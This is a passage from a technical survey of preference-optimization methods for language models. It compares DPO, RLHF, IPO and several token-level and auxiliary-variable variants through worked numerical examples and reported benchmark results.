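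Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ favors response 1 at the expense of response 2. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared constant. No θ can give both response 1 and response 2 a higher implicit reward than response 3, even though their true rewards are higher.

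Suppose β = 10 and the data compares only responses 1 and 3. The true reward gap between them is 1 and the implicit reward gap is βθ, so DPO sets θ = 0.1. This fits the data perfectly but lowers the probability of response 2, the best response, from 0.333 to 0.301. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. The trained policy implies that 88 percent of judges prefer response 1 to response 2, when the true figure is 27 percent.

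RLHF restricted to the same class, with the true reward, moves θ in the opposite direction. A first-order approximation, which Gopalan and colleagues relate to a natural gradient step in reinforcement learning, gives θ = −0.05. Solving the objective exactly gives θ = −0.053 and an expected reward of 1.018. With the true reward, restricted RLHF cannot reduce expected reward below that of the reference policy, because the reference policy is in the class and has no KL penalty.

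Comparing these two results directly is unfair to DPO, however. A reward model trained only on responses 1 and 3 would know nothing about response 2 either. The fairer test includes some comparisons of every pair. Then a reward model with a free score for each response recovers the rewards exactly from the true preference probabilities, however unequal the counts. DPO still depends on them, as the calculations for β = 10 show:

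| Method | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1 and 3, 5 of each other pair | 0.040 | 0.347, 0.320, 0.333 | 0.987 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 1.014 |
| Restricted RLHF, true reward | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 1.018 |
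| Tabular optimum | none | 0.332, 0.367, 0.301 | 1.067 |

The sign of θ changes when the data contains about 3.6 times as many comparisons of responses 1 and 3 as of each other pair. Above that ratio, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. Neither more data of the same composition nor a better optimizer fixes this. Poor coverage is not the cause, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third and the data includes comparisons of all three pairs.

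In the same example, RLHF does better than DPO because its separate reward model can represent scores that its policy cannot. If the reward model had the policy's limitation and could only assign scores of the form s, −s and 0, it would learn s = 0.40 from the unequal counts. Optimizing the policy for that reward would give θ = 0.040, the same answer as DPO.

### Auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives DPO some of this extra freedom by adding an auxiliary number to the implicit reward of each response during training. If these numbers were unrestricted, they could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would have nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore limits them to reward changes that, to a first approximation, do not move the restricted RLHF optimum.

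One such change in the example is adding the same amount c to the rewards of responses 1 and 2. Near the uniform policy, θ only shifts probability between these two responses, so a bonus they share doesn't favor moving θ in either direction. AuxDPO can express the rewards βθ + c, −βθ + c and 0. Setting these equal to 1, 2 and 0 gives c = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5, so θ = −0.05 at β = 10. All three preference probabilities now match the true ones, and the counts no longer matter.

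The approximation is good only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with values that fit β = 1. AuxDPO gave θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20, compared with 0.895 for DPO with the unequal counts. AuxDPO avoided the reversal, but its θ was only about half that of the exact restricted RLHF optimum at β = 1, which is close to −1.0 and has an expected reward of 1.42. Language models are often trained with a β of 0.1, where the theory gives even less assurance that the approximation is good.

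For a language model, AuxDPO learns two auxiliary numbers per preference pair, one for each response. Each number is multiplied by the gradient of its response's log-probability under the reference policy, and a penalty pushes the sum of these products over responses toward zero. The example has more responses than parameters, so there are rewards the policy cannot express, but the largest language model has 8 billion weights and the UltraFeedback data has only about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 auxiliary numbers. The gradients are therefore probably linearly independent, in which case the constraint holds exactly only when every auxiliary number is zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation avoids this by enforcing the constraint loosely, one batch at a time, and by adding a term that keeps the numbers away from zero, so the experiments test a heuristic inspired by the theory.

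The heuristic did well on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten answer options each, in subjects from law to chemistry. In one run, the team trained all the weights of Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro. In another, they trained on 80 percent of MMLU-Pro, with the correct option as the preferred response, and tested on the rest. DPOP in the table is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty to keep the probability of preferred responses high.

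| Loss | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

With 12,000 questions, the sampling error is below half a point, so the choice of questions does not explain the gaps in the middle column. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, such as history, where it fell from 38.06 to 32.55 percent, while AuxDPO reached 47.41 percent. IPO did better than AuxDPO with the smaller Llama3.2-1B on a test of whether the model scores the correct option above a wrong one. The model gained 14.58 percent over its starting accuracy with IPO and 12.52 percent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also needed far more memory, with about 81 GiB reserved on most of the graphics processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

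It is harder to tell whether the gains come from repairing a restricted policy class. If they do, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO should grow as the class shrinks. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training only the last 25, 50 or 75 percent of the network's layers, and in some runs only the last layer or a small add-on to it, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO's lead was significant in the most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. The 12-point lead after full training on UltraFeedback fits the theory less well, because the policy class is largest there. The auxiliary numbers may also help in another way, for instance by accounting for judgments that would otherwise distort the policy.

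### When a separate reward model helps

Which method loses more performance depends on whether the policy or the reward model is limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyze the combinations of these limitations, assuming exact optimization and unlimited data. They score each final policy by the KL-regularized objective with the true reward.

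If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better, as in the example with three responses. If the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF because it does not use the reward model. If both the policy class and the reward model fall short but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. If both fall short and one is more expressive than the other, either method can do better, and the difference in expressiveness alone does not determine which.

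Online DPO repeatedly collects new data by sampling responses from the current policy and having them judged, but this does not always help. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy have the same limitation. They also construct a case in which only the policy is limited and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

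The experiments compared RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using three random seeds and an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer and output. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weakened policy, while online DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a full policy. When both were weakened, RLHF did worse, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. These results agree with the theory, but the model was far smaller than current ones.

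Shi and colleagues sort older results into the same scheme. They attribute DPO's success against PPO in the original film-review experiment to a weak reward model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also won when PPO received the true scores.

A policy can need more capacity than a reward model to express the same preferences, because it has to choose each token in view of everything that may follow, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished response. The usual sizes of large models may therefore favor DPO less than they seem to. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, for example, paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion.

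With finite data, learning a reward first can also help, even though a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the judgments it learned from. If the reward is simpler than the policy, as Swamy and colleagues suppose, learning it first narrows the search. Shi and colleagues prove this advantage for a constructed task with two-token responses, in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward learner that exploits this has a squared error of order k log(d)/n after n comparisons, while any estimator of the DPO policy has an error of order d/n once n is large enough. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. DPO loses the simplicity because its probability for the first token must also reflect the value of possible second tokens, which depends on all d features.

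This result depends on a sparse reward and an estimator designed to find it, so it does not show that reward models always need less data. In experiments with GPT-2-large and 1,000 to 9,000 judged pairs on helpfulness or safety, a reward model did outperform DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. Shi and colleagues also cite Swamy and colleagues' Pythia 1.4B experiments, where online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO. A policy class that is too small would explain the small improvement.

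### Losses with no link to RLHF

One can also choose a loss that has no connection with RLHF for constraints to break. TYPO, the loss that Hu and colleagues propose, is the sum of two terms. The first is log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) for each judged pair, and the second is λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), estimated from responses generated beforehand by the reference policy. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) keep this loss as one version of a method they call EXPO. The other version uses the policy's share for the preferred response, π_θ(y_w|x)/[π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)]. It penalizes the squared difference between this share and a target, which is λ times the reference policy's share, plus 1 − λ.

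These losses have a different optimal policy from DPO's. In the earlier example, 73 percent of judges prefer a, and the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.2. EXPO's probability for a approaches 0.73 as λ goes to zero, while DPO's approaches 1 as β goes to zero. If the reference policy's probability for a is already 0.73, EXPO keeps it there, but DPO with β = 1 raises it to 0.88. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure of DPO to preserve a good policy, and they prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, has the same failure.

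Whether matching the judges' split is a failure depends on why they disagree. If they have different tastes, answering in proportion to those tastes keeps some variety. If answer a is correct and 27 percent of judges made a mistake, EXPO's ideal policy repeats their mistake 27 percent of the time.

With Llama-3-Base-8B on AlpacaEval 2, the squared version of EXPO had a length-controlled win rate of 20.3 percent, compared with 16.7 for DPO and 13.3 for IPO. Without the length correction, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6 percent. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Pythia 2.8B gave more varied answers after training with EXPO than with DPO. Across 25 responses to each prompt, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.33 to 0.35 for EXPO and 0.29 for DPO.

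Hu and colleagues argue that constraints are not a problem for EXPO, because its justification never relied on an unconstrained optimum. That justification does still hold under constraints, but the result still depends on sampling frequencies. With a uniform reference policy, the first term of TYPO is the DPO loss at β = 1. In the example with three responses and unequal counts, a small λ therefore gives θ close to 0.40 and an expected reward of about 0.90, below the starting value of 1. A larger λ shrinks the step without changing its direction, and the squared version also moves toward the wrong response. The policy that EXPO aims for is outside the restricted class too, so EXPO can only reach a projection of it, which depends on the counts.

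## Splitting responses into tokens before or after the optimum is solved

The DPO derivation solves for the optimal policy over whole responses, then splits log π(y|x) into per-token terms. *From r to Q* splits responses into tokens first and solves for the optimal policy at each token. It still reaches the DPO loss because its choice model compares whole responses. Several later losses apply the choice model to individual tokens or give each token its own weight, and some terms then no longer cancel.

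### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states in which an agent picks actions. For a language model, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far (the prefix), and the action a_t is the next token. Each action leads to exactly one new state, which is the previous state with the token appended. Each token can have a reward r(s_t, a_t), and a single score for the whole response can be assigned to the last token.

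Two functions describe what lies ahead. V*(s) is the highest expected total, reward minus KL penalty, that a policy can collect from state s to the end of the response. It is zero once the response is complete. Q*(s, a) is the total after writing token a in state s and continuing optimally, not counting the penalty for a itself:

Q*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}).

Choosing a token in state s is now the problem that DPO solves for whole responses, with Q* in place of the reward. It has the same kind of solution:

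π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/β), with V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β).

Together with the definition of Q*, this is the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because V* is a smoothed maximum of the Q* values. Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref(a|s) in Q*. With that convention, any language model's raw token scores are the optimal Q-function for some token reward.

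In a two-token example, the first token is A or B and the second is C or D. The reference policy picks each with probability 0.5, and β = 1. The first token has no reward. After A, the reward is 2 for C and 0 for D. After B, it is 1 for either token. Working backward, V* is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.434 after A, 1 after B, and 1.240 at the prompt. The optimal policy starts with A with probability 0.607 and then writes C with probability 0.881. The reference policy's expected reward is 1 after either first token, but the optimal policy favors A because it can then choose C more often.

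### Why the same loss comes out

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and inserting the definition of Q* gives an equation for each token:

β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t).

The right side is the token's advantage, which is its reward plus the resulting change in value. When we add these equations over a response, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V*(x), the value of the prompt.

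For the response AC, the token terms are 0.194 and 0.566, which add up to 0.760, or 2 − 1.240. For BC, they are −0.240 and 0, which add up to −0.240, or 1 − 1.240. The 1.240 in both sums is V*(x), which equals β log Z(x) in the whole-response derivation. It cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, leaving the true reward gap of 1. Bradley-Terry, applied to the summed rewards, therefore gives a probability of 0.73 that AC is preferred to BC. Replacing π* with the policy being trained yields the DPO loss.

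The cancellation requires more than optimality. Both responses must start from the same prompt, since otherwise two different starting values remain. Both must also be complete. If training data cuts a response off at 512 tokens, for example, the value of the unfinished text stays in the sum. Each token must lead to a single next state, and the choice model must depend on the sum of the token rewards.

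Splitting first also gives each token's log ratio a meaning. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. A DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B gave low scores to the wrong tokens and left most others nearly unchanged, although its training data contained judgments of whole summaries only. This can happen because an error that will lower the final reward also lowers the value of the text as soon as it appears, so the penalty falls on that token. However, the evidence is only a few examples, and the scores need not match a judge's rating of each token, because comparisons of whole responses cannot determine how the reward divides among tokens.

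The same algebra implies that the response with the best penalized reward is also the most probable response under π*. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. On 256 Reddit posts, five beams raised the win rate against the preferred reference summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the team attributes to over-optimizing a learned reward.

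An advantage also depends on the reference policy. If the reference generated C after A only 10 percent of the time, the value after A would drop from 1.434 to 0.494, and the optimal policy would start with A 38 percent of the time instead of 61 percent, even though the rewards are unchanged. Shi and colleagues argue that this dependence is one reason a policy can be harder to learn than a reward model.

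### TDPO: the reference policy writes the rest

TDPO (token-level DPO, 2024) also splits first but makes a different optimality assumption. In its objective, as *TokenRatio* presents it, the policy picks one token at a given prefix and the token's value assumes that the reference policy writes the rest. Solving for the best policy gives

A_ref(s, a) = β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*),

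where A_ref is the expected reward after token a minus the reference policy's average at that prefix, and the KL divergence compares the two next-token distributions there. In the example, the reference policy earns 1 on average after A or B, so this optimum starts with A half the time. Its score on the original KL-regularized objective is 1.217, slightly below the maximum of 1.240.

These advantages telescope as well. Their sum is the total reward minus the reference policy's expected reward at the prompt, which cancels in Bradley-Terry. The KL terms remain, because the two responses pass through different prefixes. TDPO keeps them in the loss as a "sequential KL", the sum of the divergences along a response:

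−log σ(DPO margin + β[sequential KL of y_w − sequential KL of y_l]).

Training can compute these terms exactly because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. For the TDPO optimum in the example, AC has a log ratio of 0.566 and a sequential KL of 0.434, while both are 0 for BC. The total is again the reward gap of 1, so TDPO's cancellation is sound. TDPO uses the same choice model as DPO, but its loss differs because it makes a different assumption about how the response continues after each token.

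### TBPO: a choice model for every token

*TokenRatio* (2026) introduced TBPO (Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization), which changes the choice model. At each step t, TBPO compares the t-th token of the preferred response with the t-th token of the rejected one and applies Bradley-Terry to the difference between their scores. Once the responses diverge, these two tokens follow different prefixes. The policy is optimal in the same sense as in TDPO.

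TBPO-Q scores a token by Q_ref, the expected reward if the reference policy completes the response. Substituting the optimal policy gives the log-odds of a token preference:

β log[π*(a_w|s_w)/π_ref(a_w|s_w)] − β log[π*(a_l|s_l)/π_ref(a_l|s_l)] + β[log Z(s_w) − log Z(s_l)].

The last bracket is zero only if both prefixes have the same partition function. In the example, C has a Q value of 2 after A and 1 after B, so the choice model gives a probability of 0.73. The corresponding log ratios are 0.566 and 0, which would predict only 0.64. The gap between the Q values is 0.434 larger than the gap between the log ratios, and this is the difference between the two values of log Z. TBPO accounts for it with a correction weight, w_t = Z(s_l)/Z(s_w), which is 0.65 here. The weight keeps the loss from crediting the last token with an advantage that the better prefix already had.

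TBPO-A scores tokens by the advantage A_ref, and its weight is the exponential of the KL divergence at the losing prefix minus the KL divergence at the winning prefix. TBPO-Q and TBPO-A are in general different choice models, although *TokenRatio* treats them as two estimates of the same correction. TBPO-Q counts the quality of a good prefix again at every later token, while TBPO-A counts only what each token adds. The two coincide in the example only because the reference policy expects the same reward after A as after B.

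Neither weight is available before training. TBPO-Q predicts log Z with a small extra network on top of the language model's last layer, but this prediction has no direct target because Q_ref is never observed. TBPO-A substitutes the current policy for π* and estimates each divergence from the probability ratio of a single token. Both versions average the loss over the length of the shorter response, so if one response has 200 tokens and the other 300, the loss leaves out the last 100 tokens of the longer one.

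*TokenRatio* proves that the ideal token-level loss recovers the optimal policy, given the exact weights, enough model capacity and data covering every combination of prefixes and tokens. The argument for moving from this ideal loss to one that works with ordinary labels is weaker. TBPO sets the probability that a whole response wins equal to the product of its step probabilities. If one response has a 0.62 probability of winning each of two steps, it wins overall with probability 0.39, and the other response wins with probability 0.14. The remaining 0.47 is the probability that the steps disagree, but a judge who must pick one response never reports such a case. Rescaling 0.39 and 0.14 to sum to one gives the first response a probability of 0.73, the same as Bradley-Terry on the summed scores.

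The proof for the trainable loss also swaps winner and loser at one step while leaving the earlier tokens' labels unchanged. The swap is valid at the first step, or where the earlier tokens are evenly matched. Elsewhere it changes the target. In the two-step case, the log-odds are 0.5 at each step, but the trainable loss pushes both toward 1, the log-odds of the whole comparison. That target suits TBPO-Q better than TBPO-A, because Q_ref predicts the final reward. *TokenRatio* describes TBPO as a surrogate derived from preferences over whole responses.

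The experiments also used a different loss function from DPO's. With the paper's settings, the loss at each step becomes (e^(−m) − m − 1)/4, where m is the corrected margin. At m = 0, its slope has magnitude 1/2, the same as the logistic loss used in DPO. As m grows, the logistic loss's slope shrinks to zero, but this one shrinks only to 1/4 in magnitude, so TBPO keeps pushing up the margin on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

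The team trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged their scores over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The table also lists Llama 3 8B scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.59 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
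| TBPO with w_t = 1 | not tested | 68.37 | 76.23 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 78.92 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 79.22 |

TBPO keeps about half of its lead over DPO on Llama 3 when the weight is fixed at 1, which leaves out the correction that the derivation requires. This drop supports the correction. The shape of the loss function is probably not the main cause of the lead, since BPO, which applies the same family of losses to whole responses, averaged 65.72, below DPO. TBPO-Q and TBPO-A nearly tie, which suggests that the choice between these two token-level models matters little in practice. With the labels swapped in 10 percent of the pairs, both versions fell to about 67.5, still above DPO trained on clean labels. Training took 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q and 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A, compared with 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO.

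### Weighting tokens inside one comparison

Another group of losses keeps a single comparison per pair but multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight. The token-first algebra shows when such a loss has an exact derivation. Suppose that the weight w(s) is positive and depends only on the prefix, so that it is fixed before the policy picks the next token. The KL penalty in state s then has strength βw(s), and the optimal policy satisfies

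βw(s_t) log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t),

with V* computed for the weighted penalty. The sum telescopes as before and V*(x) cancels. If the weight depends on the chosen token or on later text, this solution no longer applies.

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use weights of this second kind. They first train an ordinary DPO model and take its implicit reward for each token, r̂. A token's weight is 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. Tokens with a higher r̂ therefore count more in the preferred response and less in the rejected one.

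Zhu and colleagues solve a separate problem for each token, using only its immediate reward and a distribution of prefixes that does not depend on the policy. Because the equations contain no future values, the terms don't telescope across tokens, and a partition function remains at every prefix. They collect these partition terms in a quantity δ and drop it. They prove that σ(φ + δ) and σ(φ), where φ is the weighted margin, increase in the same directions because δ does not depend on the policy.

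This is true for a single pair with a single label, but the loss averages over many judgments. If 73 percent of judges prefer one response, the full formula fits best when φ + δ = 1 and the shortened one when φ = 1. In the two-token example with all weights set to 1, δ is 0.434 for AC against BC, so dropping it raises the target for φ from 0.566 to 1. The shortened loss is then exactly DPO, and its optimum is the RLHF policy that starts with A with probability 0.607. The derivation began from a different optimum, which starts with A with probability 0.5. The proof by Zhu and colleagues is therefore not enough to justify their averaged loss.

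TGDPO nevertheless beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four of their settings. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labels from the reward model PairRM, its win rate was 43.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.3 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.7 and 30.4 percent for DPO. Training DPO until its loss converged lowered its Arena-Hard win rate to 17.9 percent, while TGDPO's 34.3 percent came from a converged run. However, TGDPO needs a finished DPO model first, and it scored below DPO in one setting on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

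*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives token weights from the model itself. Its method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to choose the better of the two responses. It then measures the attention from the one-token verdict to each response token, averages this over both orders of presentation, and scales the weights to average 1 within each response. A token's weight therefore depends on the text after it and on the competing response.

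Huang and colleagues define a weighted log-probability for whole responses and repeat the steps of DPO. A single Z(x) appears and cancels. But the objective averages over responses from the actual policy, while the logarithm contains the weighted policy, so the expression to minimize is not a KL divergence and the resulting formula does not describe its minimum. They acknowledge this, calling their solution near-optimal and the true optimum intractable, and prove a bound on the distance between the two.

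The bound is informative only when the weights are nearly equal. With the base model, the largest weight in a preferred response averaged 12.4 percent of the total, and the average length was 269 tokens, so the top token counted about 33 times as much as an average one. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so a bound on it is uninformative unless it is below 1. With weights this uneven, that happens only if no token's log ratio exceeds about 0.00003, so the bound is uninformative in practice.

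AttentionPO's results against DPO depended on the starting model and the benchmark:

| Loss | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0% | 54.0% | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| TDPO | 37.7% | 41.0% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 52.1% | 21.6% | 49.7% |

The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. TDPO did far worse than DPO here, although it beat DPO on Llama 3 in the *TokenRatio* experiments. Huang and colleagues used settings from an earlier tuning search for most of the other losses, but not for TDPO, which may explain part of the difference. The tokens with the largest weights included "True", "No", "Yes" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". They look more like signs of a verdict than the places where an answer succeeds or fails.

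In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) split responses into sentences, a unit between the token and the whole response. GPT-4o scores each sentence on five aspects, such as correctness and clarity. The loss then pairs the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst sentences of the rejected one and applies a separate Bradley-Terry comparison to each pair. The paired sentences follow different prefixes, as the tokens do in TBPO, but the loss doesn't correct for this.

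Li and colleagues justify each separate comparison by setting β to zero in the rest of the response. This removes the KL penalty there, but without the penalty the rewards can no longer be recovered from the log ratios, so the cancellation doesn't follow. The measured gain was small. On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO scored 27.0 percent with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 25.9 percent for DPO, and 30.3 percent with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, compared with 29.4 percent. The 95 percent intervals extend about 2 points in each direction.

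### When the environment writes some of the tokens

In a conversation or a task with tools, part of the transcript comes from outside the model, such as a user's reply or a page returned by a search engine. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training web-browsing agents with DPO on full transcripts, but their derivation requires that each action lead to a single next state. If an action can lead to several states, Q* contains the average of V* over them. The sum then leaves a term for luck at every such step, equal to the value of what the environment returned minus the value expected beforehand.

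Suppose an agent can answer directly, which earns a reward of 1, or search first. Half the time, a search finds a useful page and the answer earns 4. Otherwise, the answer earns 0. The reference policy searches half the time, and β = 1. Searching has an expected reward of 2, so the optimal policy searches with probability 0.73.

DPO misses this value even with unlimited data from judges who follow Bradley-Terry on the final reward. If the loss includes the page's text, it treats the page as the agent's own choice. The fitted policy then searches with probability 0.91, and the model learns to predict useful pages more often than the search engine returns them. If the loss leaves out the page, the policy searches with probability 0.61, because that is how often judges prefer a transcript with a search to one without.

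A tool with predictable output, such as a calculator, doesn't cause this error as long as the loss omits the tool's tokens. Comparing two single replies to the same conversation history also avoids the error if the judges score only those replies.

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a 2024 method from robot control, avoids the luck terms by changing the choice model. It assumes that people judge behavior by regret, or how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The probability of preferring one segment to another then depends on the difference between their summed advantages instead of their summed rewards. Each advantage already equals β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], or β log π*(a|s) in CPL's original form without a reference policy, so substituting this expression gives a loss directly, without telescoping. The compared segments can start in different states, stop halfway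 and pass through random events, which is why Rafailov and colleagues describe CPL as applying to general decision processes.

In the search example, a judge who judges by regret prefers searching with probability 0.73, whatever page the search returned. A loss over the agent's own actions then recovers the optimal policy. But this judge must ignore bad luck and know how good each decision was when the agent made it. A person who reads a finished transcript with a wrong answer may well blame the search. For two complete responses to the same prompt, without outside events, the regret and reward models make identical predictions, because the summed advantage is the summed reward minus V*(x), which is the same for both responses. Ordinary preference data therefore cannot be used to tell which model describes people better.

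Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), a 2024 loss for language agents, keeps the reward-based choice model but changes the KL penalty. The new penalty applies to differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Treating this measure as one free distribution gives a single partition function for all states, so every turn contributes the same constant. Transcripts with more turns still contain more of these constants, so DMPO also normalizes for length to make them cancel.

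The weak point is the assumption that the solution is unconstrained. An agent can choose how often to search, but it cannot make useful pages more common than useless ones. In the search example, the unconstrained solution does make them more common, because useful pages lead to more reward. The constants cancel exactly, but they may do so at an optimum that no policy can reach.

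## IPO: optimizing preference probabilities without a Bradley-Terry reward

The losses derived so far use a choice model, nearly always Bradley-Terry, to turn judgments into rewards. IPO (identity preference optimization) skips the reward and puts the preference probability directly into the KL-regularized objective, so the optimality assumption comes after the judgments instead of before them.

### The ΨPO objective

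Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a judge prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from an objective they call ΨPO:

maximize over π: E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is sampled from the policy π and y′ from μ. Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. Averaging Ψ over y′ gives each response y a single number g(y), so the objective is the RLHF objective with g as the reward. Its optimum has the usual form, with π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

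If Ψ is the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)], and Bradley-Terry holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the competing responses y′ gives r(y) minus a constant. The optimum is therefore the same as for RLHF and DPO, and it does not depend on μ.

IPO uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q, so the reward of a response is p(y ≻ μ), the average probability that it is preferred to a response sampled from μ. This probability is defined even if people's choices don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Log-odds are unbounded, and they rise by 0.41 when a preference probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6 but by 2.31 when it goes from 0.99 to 0.999. The log-odds version therefore gives the largest reward increases for making near-certain preferences slightly more certain.

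In the two-response example, 73 percent of judges prefer a, and a has probability 0.2 under the reference policy. The average winning probability of a exceeds that of b by 0.23 for any μ. IPO with τ = 1 raises the log-odds of a from −1.39 to −1.16 and its probability to 0.24. DPO with β = 1 raises the probability to 0.405. Most of this difference comes from using different units, because a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1 corresponds here to a winning-probability gap of only 0.23. IPO with τ = 0.23 would also give 0.405. With more than two responses, changing τ generally can't make the two policies equal.

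### From the objective to a squared loss

Write h(y, y′) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)], which is DPO's margin without the factor β. For the optimal policy, every pair satisfies

h(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ.

A squared loss could push h toward the right side, but the average winning probabilities are unknown, and each judgment compares y with only one rival. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore replace the bracket with a label I, which is 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise. This is the wrong target for a single pair, but over all pairs the replacement changes the expected loss only by a constant. This holds because y and y′ are independent draws from the same μ, and because h is a term for y minus a term for y′, so the expectation combines each response's term with comparisons against all of its rivals.

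Each judgment enters this loss in both orders, once as (h − 1/τ)² and once as h². Their average is a single square plus a constant, which gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²].

In the example with τ = 1, the target for h is 0.5 in 73 percent of the judgments and −0.5 in the other 27 percent. The loss is smallest when h equals the average of these targets, 0.23, which matches the optimum of the objective.

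Violating the independence condition can change IPO's solution. Suppose there are three responses, a uniform reference policy, τ = 1, and judges who always prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. If the data compares all three pairs equally often, IPO gives the responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, which is the exact optimum for a uniform μ. If the data omits the comparison of a and c, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, although the judges haven't changed. Real data sets often break the condition. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses a version of UltraFeedback for training that pairs the highest-scoring of four responses with a random one. The condition also fails when the data always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's. The loss still has a minimum in these cases, but the minimum no longer reflects the average probability of winning.

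Even with independent draws, the optimum depends on which rivals are common. With the same three responses, a leads b by 0.45 in average winning probability if 80 percent of rivals are b and the rest are split evenly. If 80 percent are c, which loses to both, the lead is 0.10. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy. DPO's tabular optimum does not depend on μ if Bradley-Terry holds and the data covers every response, but IPO loses this property by dropping the choice model.

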